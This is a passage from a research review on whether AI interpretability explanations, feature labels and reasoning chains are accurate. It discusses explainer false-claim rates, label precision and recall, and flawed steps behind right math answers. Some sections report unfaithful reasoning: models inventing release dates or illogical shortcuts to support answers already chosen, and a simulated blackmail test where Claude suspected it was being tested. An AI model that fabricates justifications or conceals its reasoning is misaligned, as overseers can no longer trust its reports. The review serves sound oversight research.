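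The two results are compatible because the questions are easy to answer from a few true claims. If an explanation from the Gemma-3-12B NLA made a dozen claims, about two would be true, and one of those may well state the topic. The false claims help too. The explanation of the sentence about Jonn Hart gets his real name wrong, but a reader would still learn from it that the source is in English, uses the present tense and reveals a man's real name. Claim accuracy is about three times as high for Gemma-3-27B as for Qwen2.5-7B, but answer accuracy differs by only six percentage points.

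These figures are lower than those for Opus 4.6, but the choice of texts may account for part of the gap. The sentence about Jonn Hart is twelve words long. A verbalizer that usually describes longer passages will make its usual number of claims about those twelve words, even though they contain very little that a claim could correctly describe.

*WorkspaceBench* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) has a result that sounds even worse. Denamganaï reports that the study found that nearly every NLA readout contains a claim that the surrounding context directly contradicts. One of the four researchers, Euan Ong, also worked on the original NLA paper. The study tested whether various methods can reveal the intermediate steps that a model, Qwen3.6-27B, takes without writing them down. For example, when asked for the chemical symbol of element 26, the model should identify the element as iron before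 answering "Fe". NLAs often did reveal such steps. To measure false claims, the researchers had a language model mark any wrong claims in each readout, then calculated the share of readouts with at least one.

That score is hard to compare with the share of claims that are true, because a single error makes a whole readout count as wrong. If each explanation makes ten claims, as in the earlier example, and four claims in five are true, about nine explanations in ten will contain an error. Errors in "nearly every readout" are therefore consistent with claims that are far more accurate than those Lek and colleagues found, or equally inaccurate. But for someone who wants to rely on a whole explanation, the share with at least one error is more relevant.

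### Whether training makes the claims worse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during further training. Their deletion experiments suggest that true claims help reconstruction more than false ones, so training ought to have made explanations more accurate. Lek and colleagues, who retrained NLAs for three open models, found that confabulation rose along with the FVE. Zhang and Turner, working with Qwen2.5-7B, found that the share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training.

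The result from Lek and colleagues needs some unpacking, because their headline correlations are not between FVE and false claims alone. They use an index,

I(*t*) = ½ [ R(*t*)/R(0) + D(*t*)/D(0) ]

where R(*t*) is the assertion risk after *t* training updates, D(*t*) is the number of writing defects per explanation, and time 0 is the end of the warm start. Writing defects include unclear or unfinished sentences, statements that conflict with each other, and needless repetition. The correlation between this index and the FVE was 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.90 for Apertus-v1.5-8B (another small open model) and 0.96 for Gemma-3-12B.

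Most of the index's rise seems to come from the writing. By late in training, the assertion risk had risen by at most 11 percentage points, to roughly 80%, so the first ratio can hardly have exceeded 1.2. Defects had risen by between 0.71 and 1.00 per explanation, to about 1.5, so the second ratio was around 2 or more. A correlation of 0.96 with the index therefore does not imply an equally strong correlation with falsehood. Any two quantities that climb steadily during the same training run will also correlate strongly, whether or not one causes the other.

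On small open models, Zhang and Turner's results roughly agree with those of Lek and colleagues. Zhang and Turner report that implausible claims rose from 79% to about 92%, and this 13-point rise is close to the largest that Lek and colleagues saw. The change looks much steeper when measured as a fall in plausible claims, because nearly two thirds of them disappeared.

The studies also agree, perhaps by luck, on the share of a trained Qwen NLA's claims that are supported. DeepSeek judged 7.4% of the released NLA's claims to be supported, and Zhang and Turner's judge, Claude Opus 4.8, gave 7.6% for the NLA they trained. But when Lek and colleagues trained their own NLA for the same model, using warm-start summaries written by a Qwen model instead of Claude, DeepSeek judged 16.3% of its claims to be supported. The share can evidently differ between two versions of the same recipe by almost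 as much as the change during training that the studies disagree about.

The flat rate for Claude still needs explaining. Claude Opus 4.6 is much more capable than Qwen2.5-7B, and in the table above the two larger open models have more accurate explanations. But this shows only that a better model may end training with more accurate claims, not that the rate would stay flat during training.

Too little training also doesn't explain why the damage didn't appear in Anthropic's NLAs. Their FVE typically rose from 0.3 or 0.4 after the warm start to between 0.6 and 0.8. In Zhang and Turner's run, it rose only from 0.61 to 0.70, yet the claims got much worse, so the amount of reconstruction gained doesn't explain the damage.

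The three groups also counted different things. Haiku extracted only claims that the passage could settle. Zhang and Turner's judge had instructions to skip claims of unknown truth, give partial credit generously, and score nonsensical claims as zero. All NLA training seems to produce more nonsense as it goes on, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw a steady decline in writing quality. If one study counts a garbled sentence as a false claim and another extracts no claim from it, the first will report falling accuracy and the second may not. This could explain a good part of the disagreement, but finding out how much would require running the different judges on the same explanations.

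A shift towards more specific claims could have a similar effect. Suppose that half of an NLA's claims concern themes, with the rest split evenly between entities and details. At the accuracy rates for Opus 4.6, overall accuracy would be 45%. If training reduced themes to a fifth of the claims, with the rest still split evenly, overall accuracy would fall to about 34%, even though each kind of claim was as likely to be true as before. Such a shift is plausible because explanations become more informative during training. Reporting accuracy separately for themes, entities and details at each stage of training would reveal it.

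Whichever trend is right, joint training can't be the main source of the false claims. In Zhang and Turner's run, 79% of the claims were already implausible after the warm start, before the verbalizer received any reconstruction reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also doubt that the reward directly encourages confabulation, because their rate stayed flat. A fair criticism is that the reward does so little to remove confabulation.

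### What the source text cannot settle

Checking a claim against the source text can lead us to reject one that is informative about the model. The same researchers gave Opus 4.6 the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and read the explanation at the line break. The explanation incorrectly gave the final token as "rabbit", a word that had not yet appeared, because it described the model's plan as though it were part of the text. The model went on to end the next line with "rabbit", and when the researchers altered its activation at the line break to favour a mouse, it often rhymed with "mouse" or "house".

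The warm start makes such confusions likely, because its summaries mix description with expectation. In a summary of a passage about a purge of Korean officials in 1519, for example, Claude writes that the text that follows will probably include quoted exchanges about one official's fate. If a verbalizer also mixes the two and drops the "probably", it will claim that the passage contains those exchanges. The mention of the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* might even be such a confusion, since a model processing a passage about Korean historical records could reasonably predict that the title will come up.

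Lek and colleagues exclude predictions from their count, but their judge has to recognize a prediction from its wording, and it would have counted the claim about "rabbit" as an error. Showing the judge what the model wrote next would help. Unrecognized predictions account for only some of the errors, though. The explanation that got Jonn Hart's real name wrong misstated something the model had just read.

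Judges make mistakes as well, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that Haiku sometimes did. If a judge accepts a share *a* of the true claims and a share *b* of the false ones, then

measured accuracy = *b* + (*a* − *b*) × true accuracy

Denamganaï provides realistic values of *a* and *b* from a related task, in which a Qwen model had to decide whether a conversation supported a short account. The model accepted 84% of the accounts written for that conversation and rejected 92% of those written for others. With *a* = 0.84 and *b* = 0.08, a true accuracy of 20% would appear as 23%, and one of 64% as 57%. Such a judge slightly overestimates low accuracy and underestimates high accuracy, which shrinks any change during training by about a quarter. This might hide a small trend but not a large one.

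The very low scores are unlikely to come from a judge that accepts unsupported claims too easily. The judge that Zhang and Turner used accepted only 0.7% of the claims made by an NLA that had started from deliberately false summaries, so *b* must have been tiny, at least for claims of that sort. It is harder to rule out that the judge was too strict. DeepSeek must quote the source to call a claim supported but not to call it unsupported, so any supporting evidence it misses will add to the assertion risk.

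Claim accuracy also doesn't measure what an explanation leaves out. In an experiment by Denamganaï, models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as a professor's opinion. Running the models again without the hint showed whether it had changed their answers. The activations contained information about this, since a simple classifier could partly recover it. But none of the 465 explanations for Qwen2.5-7B or the 630 for Gemma-3-12B mentioned a hint. They described the question and its topic. If all those descriptions had been accurate, the explanations would have scored 100% but still missed the reason for the answer.

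None of the accuracy rates above covers claims about the model's processing, such as whether a hint changed its answer. Lek and colleagues set such claims aside, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their results concern only the input text. Blank and colleagues argue that if most of the claims a reader can check are false, the claims nobody can check deserve little confidence. This is a sensible default, since the same verbalizer writes both, but their error rates may differ. For Opus 4.6, the error rates for claims about themes and claims about details differ by 40 percentage points within the same explanations, and "the model suspects a test" is arguably closer to a theme.

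Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide some evidence on that particular claim. They read explanations at 50 random tokens in each of many transcripts, and flagged a transcript if any of the 50 indicated that the model thought it was being tested. They flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding work, both conversations about designing tests. On 10 of 16 actual evaluations, they flagged more than 5% of transcripts. An NLA that merely described the text could produce this difference, because test questions tend to be recognizable from their wording. A further experiment is harder to explain that way. Without changing the prompts, the researchers added a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations, or subtracted it. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the direction raised the share of flagged transcripts and subtracting it lowered the share, including on two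 question sets where the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

This supports using the claims in aggregate to compare one set of transcripts with another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise against drawing stronger conclusions from it, and one of their results supports their caution. In the simulated blackmail test, Claude sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the explanations mentioned this suspicion less often than the transcripts did. The explanations did not mention it even at tokens right next to the sentence where Claude stated it.

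## Checking feature labels for false alarms and missed cases

A judge can check a claim about one passage by reading that passage. A feature label is harder to check because it is a general statement. If a neuron has the label "days of the week", a reader will expect it to be active on texts that name a day and silent on all others, and no single text can confirm that. The label can fail by covering a text on which the neuron is silent (a *false alarm*) or by leaving out a text on which the neuron is active (a *missed case*).

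### The simulation score

Large-scale automatic labelling began with Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, in three steps:

1. Run a large collection of short excerpts through GPT-2 and find those on which the neuron is most active. Show GPT-4 a few of them, with the activation at each token, and have it write a short label.
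2. Give GPT-4 the label and some excerpts without the activations, and have it guess how active the neuron is at each token.
3. Compute the correlation between the guesses and the real activations.

With *a* for the real activation at a token and *s* for the simulated one, the score is

score = average of (*a* − ā)(*s* − s̄) / (σ<sub>a</sub>σ<sub>s</sub>)

where ā and s̄ are the averages and the σs are the standard deviations. A score of 1 means that the guesses rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, more than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. The announcement also warns that even a high-scoring label could do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

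A label's score depends heavily on which excerpts are used to calculate it. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) explain in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that GPT-4 made its guesses on ten excerpts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. They show that a label can be wrong half the time and still get a perfect score on such a sample. The following invented example adapts their argument.

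Suppose a neuron labeled "days of the week" is either on or off for each of 10,000 texts, except for a few where it activates especially strongly.

| | Neuron active | Neuron silent |
|---|---|---|
| Text names a day | 100 | 100 |
| Text names no day | 50 | 9,750 |

*Precision* is the share of texts covered by the label that activate the neuron, here 100 out of 200, or 0.5. *Recall* is the share of texts activating the neuron that the label covers, here 100 out of 150, or about 0.67. False alarms lower precision, and missed cases lower recall. As a general statement, the label is false, because the neuron is inactive on half the texts that name a day, and a third of the texts that activate it don't name one.

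Suppose we score the label on ten texts, the five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. If the five strongest all name a day, the label is right about all of them. The label is wrong about a random text only if that text is one of the 100 false alarms or 50 missed cases, a probability of 1.5%. The chance that it is right about all five random texts is 0.985⁵, or about 93%. A simulator that follows the label will therefore usually score close to 1 on the ten texts, even though the correlation over all 10,000 texts is only 0.57.

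### How often high-scoring labels are wrong

Huang and colleagues tested 300 labels, drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8. To look for false alarms, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each one into a sentence. To look for missed cases, they searched a large collection of text for phrases that activated each label's neuron, and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the label covered them. They checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid.

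Even among the best-scoring 0.6% of labels, average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. On average, the neuron did not activate on about a third of the sentences where its label predicted activity, and the label missed half of the phrases that did activate it. One neuron labelled "days of the week" did not activate on a sentence about shopping for groceries on Thursday but did activate on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

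These tests are strict in two respects. Huang and colleagues counted a neuron as active at any activation above zero, so a label that correctly describes only the strong responses loses recall. Their precision measure also gives rare and common phrases the same weight. If a neuron responds only to the common phrases, its label would cause fewer false alarms in ordinary text. But a reader who takes the label literally will expect the neuron to respond to Thursdays, which it didn't.

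Some labels are too vague to test. The label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not predict activity on a question mark. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contain the phrase "related to", which is similarly vague. For the label "mentions of pizza and related food items", a checker has to decide whether that includes all Italian food before counting any errors.

### What later scores reward

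In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested the scores themselves. They took labels known to be correct, made them worse, and checked whether 18 different scores went down. In one test they made each label too narrow by removing half the inputs it covered. In the other they made it too broad by adding random inputs until it covered twice as many.

When half the sample consisted of the strongest inputs, as in the OpenAI method, the correlation fell for 88% of neurons with labels that were too narrow, but for only 60% of those with labels that were too broad. On a uniform random sample, it fell more than 99% of the time for both kinds of label. Sampling the strongest inputs therefore favours labels that cover them, even when those labels produce false alarms. EleutherAI, a research group that builds labelling tools, gives the example of a feature that responds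 to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" covers all of the feature's activity but also wrongly predicts activity on "stop" in "bus stop".

Showing human raters only the highest-activating inputs is worse still, because it measures nothing but recall. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds to pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" fits every picture that activates the neuron, so it has perfect recall, just as "pet" does, but its precision is only 0.5. In this test, recall never fell when the label became too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues write in *Beyond Top Activations* that evaluations by paid raters still typically use only the highest-activating inputs.

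A score based mainly on strong activations can also fail to detect missed cases. Oikarinen and colleagues removed inputs from the labels at random, so the missing inputs included some with the strongest activations, which the score could detect. It is much less likely to detect missed cases that are all weaker activations, as in the days-of-the-week example.

In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) found a problem of this kind in labels for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, written by a model trained on examples with high simulation scores. They measured "purity", which is low when texts that don't express the labelled concept also activate the feature strongly. (They treat the feature as a detector of the concept, so the precision in their formula corresponds to recall as defined above.) Many labels with high simulation scores had low purity, and the top tenth by simulation score had lower purity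 on average than the whole sample. Labels got high simulation scores for correctly describing part of a neuron's activity, even when they wrongly implied that this was all of it.

The same study used a "clarity" test that catches false alarms. A language model writes new texts from the label alone, and the feature should respond to them more strongly than to ordinary text. One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in "experience under one's belt", but its label was just "belt". Texts written from that label did not reliably activate the feature. On existing texts, the same label had high purity and a strong link between the rated concept and the activation. The clarity test can't find missed cases, because all its texts come from the label and so can't show what else activates the feature.

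More recent results for sparse autoencoder features are better than those for GPT-2's neurons. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests whether a feature responds to new texts that resemble the ones known to activate it. It reports that of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (6%) responded to half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 (2%) that responded to a fifth or fewer. A high score was a fair guide for most of these features, at least with respect to false alarms.

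A label may also be partly right. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines 17 features of a model that predicts protein structure, all of which had passed an earlier interpretability test. Each label names a type of residue (one unit of a protein chain) and usually a context, such as a zinc-binding site. Existing protein annotations supported all the claims about residues but only 11 of the 16 testable claims about context. The residues were highlighted in the input to the model that wrote the labels, so it could read them off, but it had to infer the context. Explanations of activations show a similar gap in accuracy between themes and details.

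### Good labels for untrained models

A label can also correctly describe when a feature is active but still mislead the reader about the model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the learned parameters of language models with random numbers, so the models retained nothing they had learned about language. The largest model had 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the randomized models' activations and had Llama-3.1-70B label the features. A judge then saw texts with some tokens marked and used the label to decide whether those tokens were the ones that activated the feature.

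In many settings, particularly with the larger models, the labels scored about as well as those for the trained models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a model a new random vector each time a token appeared, even if the token had appeared before, and the scores fell to near chance.

The control helps explain the result, because a network with fixed random parameters still turns the same word into similar activations each time, and a sparse autoencoder can pick that up. Most features of the random models responded to only one or a few tokens, which made their activity easy to predict. Their explanations could therefore score well even if they wrongly suggested that the model had learned a concept. Trained models also had features that responded to many different tokens with a common meaning, but averaging over all features hid this difference.

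Some labels were false even as descriptions of when the feature was active. In one random model, a feature responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama's label described nouns for people or entities that possess something or have authority over it. Heap and colleagues do not give this label's score, but the example shows how readily a labelling model will assign a shared meaning to texts that have only a string of letters in common.

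### Whether the feature does what the label suggests

None of these scores measures what a feature contributes to the model's output. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a neuron that is active on periods. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The label "periods" would have perfect precision and recall in both cases, and researchers could tell them apart only by changing the neuron's activation.

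Huang and colleagues devised such a test, which they illustrate with a model given "The year after 2023 is", which should continue with 2024. If a neuron labelled as responding to years carries the year that the model uses, replacing its activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Their experiments covered numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, in tasks such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital. For each task, they ranked the neurons in a layer by how well a label for the relevant concept scored. They then swapped the activations of the top few percent, followed by larger shares, and compared the results with swapping randomly chosen neurons.

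Except on tasks with numbers, using the labels to choose which neurons to edit worked about as well as choosing at random. Choosing the neurons whose activity tracked the concept most closely in the test prompts worked much better, so the layers did contain neurons that mattered. In the first layer, the top fifth of neurons chosen this way accounted for 80% of the effect. But Huang and colleagues found no task where swapping a single neuron changed the answer. A concept may be spread over hundreds of neurons, so one failed swap doesn't prove that the neuron's label is false.

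Activating texts show only what comes before the activation, so labels written from them can also miss how a feature affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active on sentences about business and competition. Amplifying it makes the model write more about war, because the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A label based on the input alone would be about business.

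They therefore also wrote labels from the words that a feature makes more likely. To compare these with the labels based on activating texts, they amplified a feature while the model wrote some text, then did the same with two other features. A judge used the label to pick out the first feature's text, which guessing would get right a third of the time. The labels based on output did better on this test, and the labels based on activating texts did better at predicting activity, with gaps of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining both kinds of information generally gave the best results on both tests. The researchers also read 100 cases in which both labels for a feature passed both tests. In 13 of them, the two labels had no clear relation to each other, so a label could predict activity well and still give a wrong idea of the feature's effect.

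Puri and colleagues measured the size of the effect by multiplying a feature's activation by various factors and recording how often the labelled concept appeared in the model's output. On their scale, 0 means no factor increased the share of outputs with the concept, and 1 means some factor brought it to 100%. Neurons in Gemma-2-2B scored about 0.01 and sparse autoencoder features about 0.17. Some of these labels may be better than their scores, because the scale ignores features that suppress a concept. But turning up a feature with the right label usually won't control a model's output as a reader might expect.

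Measuring the damage from removing a feature is a weaker test of its label than it seems. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studied models whose activations vary mostly along a single direction. A sparse autoencoder can rebuild that direction from several features that each point partly elsewhere, as long as the stray parts cancel out. If one of these features is removed, the remaining stray parts no longer cancel. In the four models where Delisle and Tan separated the effect of the stray part from that of the rest of the feature, removing only the stray part caused 88% to 100% of the average damage. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features that did the most damage when removed had no counterpart when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from a different starting point. Removing a feature labelled "references to Texas" might therefore do a lot of damage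 for reasons unrelated to Texas. Better evidence would be a specific change that the label predicts, such as worse answers about Texas and normal answers about other states.

An intervention should also produce the same shift in behaviour on similar inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) points out that this often fails to happen, so one successful intervention is little evidence for a general label. An intervention also can only distinguish between labels that predict different results. For example, adding a direction to Claude's activations made explanations mention a test more often, but Šekrst and Geld note that the direction might represent either a belief about being tested or just the artificial style of the prompt. Adding the direction would have the same effect in either case. Telling them apart would take a prompt that looks artificial but that the model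 has good reason to think is real.

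## Checking the steps behind right answers and the facts in rationales

A step in a math solution is usually easier to check than a feature label, because it is a claim about one calculation. For example, a baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 18. Asked how many rolls are left, a model writes that 4 × 12 = 46, that 46 − 18 = 30, and that 30 rolls are left. The first result is 2 too low and the second is 2 too high, so the errors cancel and the answer is right. Only one of the three claims is true, but a reward computed from the final answer would be the same as for a solution with no errors.

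### Wrong steps in grade-school math

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured how often a model's correct answers come with wrong steps. They trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model at DeepMind on grade-school word problems, then had human raters look for wrong steps in 200 problems that each version had answered correctly. They excluded wrong answers because anyone with the answer key can filter those out.

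Some versions learned from final answers alone. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers trained it further on those that ended in the right number. Other versions first learned to imitate solutions written by people. The researchers then trained one of these further, using a second model to choose the best of 96 candidates for each step. They had trained this second model on human ratings of individual steps.

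| Training | How the researchers picked one solution out of 96 | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7%) |
| Imitation of human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) |
| Final answers only | Scores from a second model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8%) |
| Imitation, then final answers only | Scores from a second model | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9%) |
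| Imitation, then choice of steps | Scores from a second model | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1%) |

The lower figure in each range counts a solution only if both raters found a mistake, and the higher figure counts it if either did. The ranges are wide and overlap, so small differences in the last column mean little.

The models in the first two rows get almost the same number of answers wrong, but the one trained on answers alone has wrong steps behind nearly twice as many of its right answers. Checking only final answers would show almost no difference between them. The model in the fourth row also had a stage of training on answers alone, but it had first been trained to imitate human solutions, and its steps were about as good as those of the model trained on step ratings. The starting point seems to matter a great deal, as it does for NLAs, which keep much of the style of their warm start.

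In one of the faulty solutions, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The question is how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly calculates 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12, but justifies the second step by writing that "there are 2 days in a day". The equations are enough to reach the answer, even though this justification makes no sense.

Uesato and colleagues expect math to be a favourable case, because a wrong step in a calculation usually leads to a wrong answer. In other fields, a false statement may not prevent a good score, and may even help to earn one.

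### How flawed solutions reach right answers

Flawed reasoning can reach a right answer even when its errors don't cancel. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, had people examine solutions to competition problems that had correct final answers. The solutions came from Qwen3-4B, a small model that had learned from final answers alone. They sorted 131 flaws into six kinds. In one kind, the error doesn't affect the answer, as when the model finds x = −5 instead of x = 5 but the question asks for |x|. In another, a bad method happens to work for the given numbers. For example, crossing out the two sixes in 16/64 correctly gives 1/4, but the same method fails for almost any other fraction.

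The model also generalized from a few cases, or assumed without proof that a triangle was equilateral, which turned out to be the case that mattered. The most common flaw, with 34 instances, was performing an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. This leaves a gap in the argument, but every statement in the solution may still be true, so claim accuracy can't be calculated directly from the share of flawed solutions. The sixth kind of flaw, the "miracle step", is a jump to the correct result after reasoning that doesn't lead there.

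Flawed solutions that reach the right answer can make a model look much more capable than it is, especially if it gets many attempts. With 1,024 attempts at each problem from a 2024 competition, the small model produced at least one sound solution for 26.7% of the problems. Counting every right answer as a success, even when the steps were flawed, would have raised that figure by 31.2 percentage points.

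Larger models had the same problem less often. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions on which every right answer from the small model had been flawed, and gave them to four leading models from 2025. GPT-5 gave 29 right answers, of which 4 were flawed. The figures were 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. The rates on ordinary questions were probably lower, since these 32 had already proved easy to answer correctly with flawed reasoning.

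### Illogical shortcuts

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looks for a more specific fault, the unfaithful shortcut, in models' solutions to problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. An unfaithful shortcut is clearly illogical reasoning that makes a problem easier and that the model doesn't acknowledge. In one solution, Claude 3.7 Sonnet applied the formula for the sum of a geometric series to a series that has no finite sum, and gave no hint that the step was invalid. Misused in this way, the formula can give false results, for example that 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + … = −1.

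The researchers chose 215 problems whose answers were hard to guess and gave them to six models. They kept only the solutions with right answers and had a language model pick out the steps each answer depended on. A version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet then answered eight questions about each of those steps. If all eight answers about a step pointed to a shortcut, the researchers read the solution themselves.

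That last stage was necessary. The same judge flagged 73 of 2,817 steps (2.6%) in genuine solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems, probably because such solutions are terse. At that rate, a sound solution with ten independent steps would have about a 23% chance of at least one false alarm.

They found shortcuts in models from all three developers they tested, although they stress that most responses from every model were faithful. Memorized answers can't explain all the cases, because some came from the December 2024 competition, which was held after the models' training data ended. On those problems, the judge flagged 17 cases among 91 solutions in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the right answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also the judge in this check, so it was rejecting steps it had written itself.

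In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) found the same inconsistency without relying on a model's judgment. They had models write proofs in a very simple formal language, so a program could find the first real error in each. Models often made inferences in their proofs that they correctly rejected in isolation. Even the best of the 24 models, which were released between late 2024 and spring 2026, did this.

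### Where current models stand

Results from early 2025 are a poor guide to the mathematical ability of today's best models. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) illustrates its argument with olympiad problems that models had answered correctly through flawed reasoning. But models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where examiners mark the written argument as well as the result. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first to get full marks there, as Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*.

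*Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) tests models on mathematics from recent research papers. One test avoids the difficulty of grading long proofs by asking a model to try to prove a statement that new research has shown to be false. Any claimed proof must contain an error, so the judge only has to decide whether the model claimed to have proved the statement. On the August 2026 edition, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed this. On a companion test, it presented every wrong answer as a guess. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, sometimes claimed to have proved false statements.

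In another of the tests, models must write their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every inference. Lean rejects the whole proof if one step fails, so a proof with a false step can't pass even if its conclusion is right. Across the three tests, GPT-6.1 Sol averages 80.6%, whereas the best model a year earlier scored a little under 20%.

Most solutions are still written in ordinary prose, which is harder to grade. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) examined the 20 largest disagreements over the grade of a proof, and 80% of them involved a polished presentation with fundamental logical errors. The automatic grader could also be too harsh. When a model abandoned one approach and then found a valid proof, the grader took off marks for the abandoned attempt, while human graders marked only the final argument. Anyone who counts false steps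 in a chain of thought must also decide whether to include abandoned attempts.

### False facts in freely written rationales

A rationale about a passage can get the facts wrong even if its logic is sound. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) therefore checked separately whether each explanation agreed with the passage and whether the answer followed from the explanation. One passage gave the number of volumes for several manga series, including 24 for *Seito Shokun!* and 64 for another title. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, explained that *Seito Shokun!* has 64 chapters and answered 64. The answer follows from this explanation, which contradicts the passage.

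In a simpler test, the passages consisted of short sentences such as "Danielle is a student", and a program could check the explanations exactly. When InstructGPT gave its answer first and then explained it, the answer followed from 95% of the explanations, but only 52% of them matched the passage. With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a stronger model, 83% matched the passage.

The published percentages imply that InstructGPT answered 137 of the 250 questions correctly, and that it gave false explanations with 17 of those answers (12%) and with 104 of its 113 wrong answers. A false explanation was therefore a strong sign of a wrong answer. Ye and Durrett used this by going through the model's five most likely answers and taking the first whose explanation matched the passage, which raised accuracy by 22 percentage points.

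On a harder set of questions about longer passages, where the model explained before answering, only 3 of 155 right answers had a false explanation. The order may be part of the reason, because a false claim in an explanation that comes first can lead to a wrong answer. A model that has already answered can invent support for whatever answer it gave.

Arcuschin and colleagues found more recent models doing something similar with facts from memory. They asked pairs of questions such as whether film A came out later than film B, and whether B came out later than A. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning, answered yes to one such question all 25 times and yes to the reverse 23 times out of 25. It supported these answers with different release dates for the same film. If the films came out at different times, one of the two answers must be right, so a right answer can rest on an invented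 date.

The researchers counted a pair as inconsistent in this way only if the answers were strongly imbalanced. By that measure, 16.3% of 7,400 pairs were inconsistent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning, 7.0% for ChatGPT-4o and 5.3% for DeepSeek R1. In a sample of the affected pairs, ChatGPT-4o had changed the facts in 92% of its pairs and Claude in 36%. Claude more often gave the same reasoning for both questions and failed to reverse its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues think the models usually settled on an answer first and then found reasons for it, but they acknowledge that the wording of a question may instead affect which date a model recalls, and the date may then determine the answer.

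### Genuine words that did not decide the prediction

A rationale selected from the input avoids errors of this kind, but it may still highlight words that did not decide the prediction. *ERASER* tests for this with two scores. The sufficiency score, as defined earlier, is the drop in the model's confidence when it receives the rationale alone, so a low score is good. The other score is

comprehensiveness = p(label | whole text) − p(label | text without the rationale)

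A high score here is good, since it means that the model was less confident without the highlighted words.

Suppose a classifier that has learned to look for numerical ratings is given the review "The plot drags, but the acting is wonderful. 9/10." Its rationale is "the acting is wonderful", which leaves out the rating.

| Text that the classifier receives | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Whole review | 0.95 |
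| "the acting is wonderful" | 0.93 |
| Review without those words | 0.94 |
| Review without "9/10" | 0.55 |

The praise for the acting would have been enough for a positive verdict, but the classifier was relying on the "9/10" rating. The rationale's sufficiency score is 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02, which is excellent, but its comprehensiveness is only 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01, while that of "9/10" is 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40. A reader of the rationale would easily, and wrongly, believe that the praise decided the verdict.

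Words with a low comprehensiveness score may still have influenced the prediction, though. If a review contains two ratings and the classifier uses both, removing either one may not change the prediction.

Both scores need to be compared with those for randomly chosen words. On a fact-checking task in *ERASER*, rationales based on attention (the weights a network gives words when combining them) had a sufficiency score of 0.122, the same as random words. Their comprehensiveness score was 0.037, against 0.034 for random words. LIME, which finds important words by testing many altered copies of the text, did much better, with a sufficiency score of 0.014 and a comprehensiveness score of 0.212. Yet on film reviews, the words chosen by attention matched the words people had marked more closely than LIME's did. People may find a rationale convincing because it contains the words they would have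 relied on themselves.

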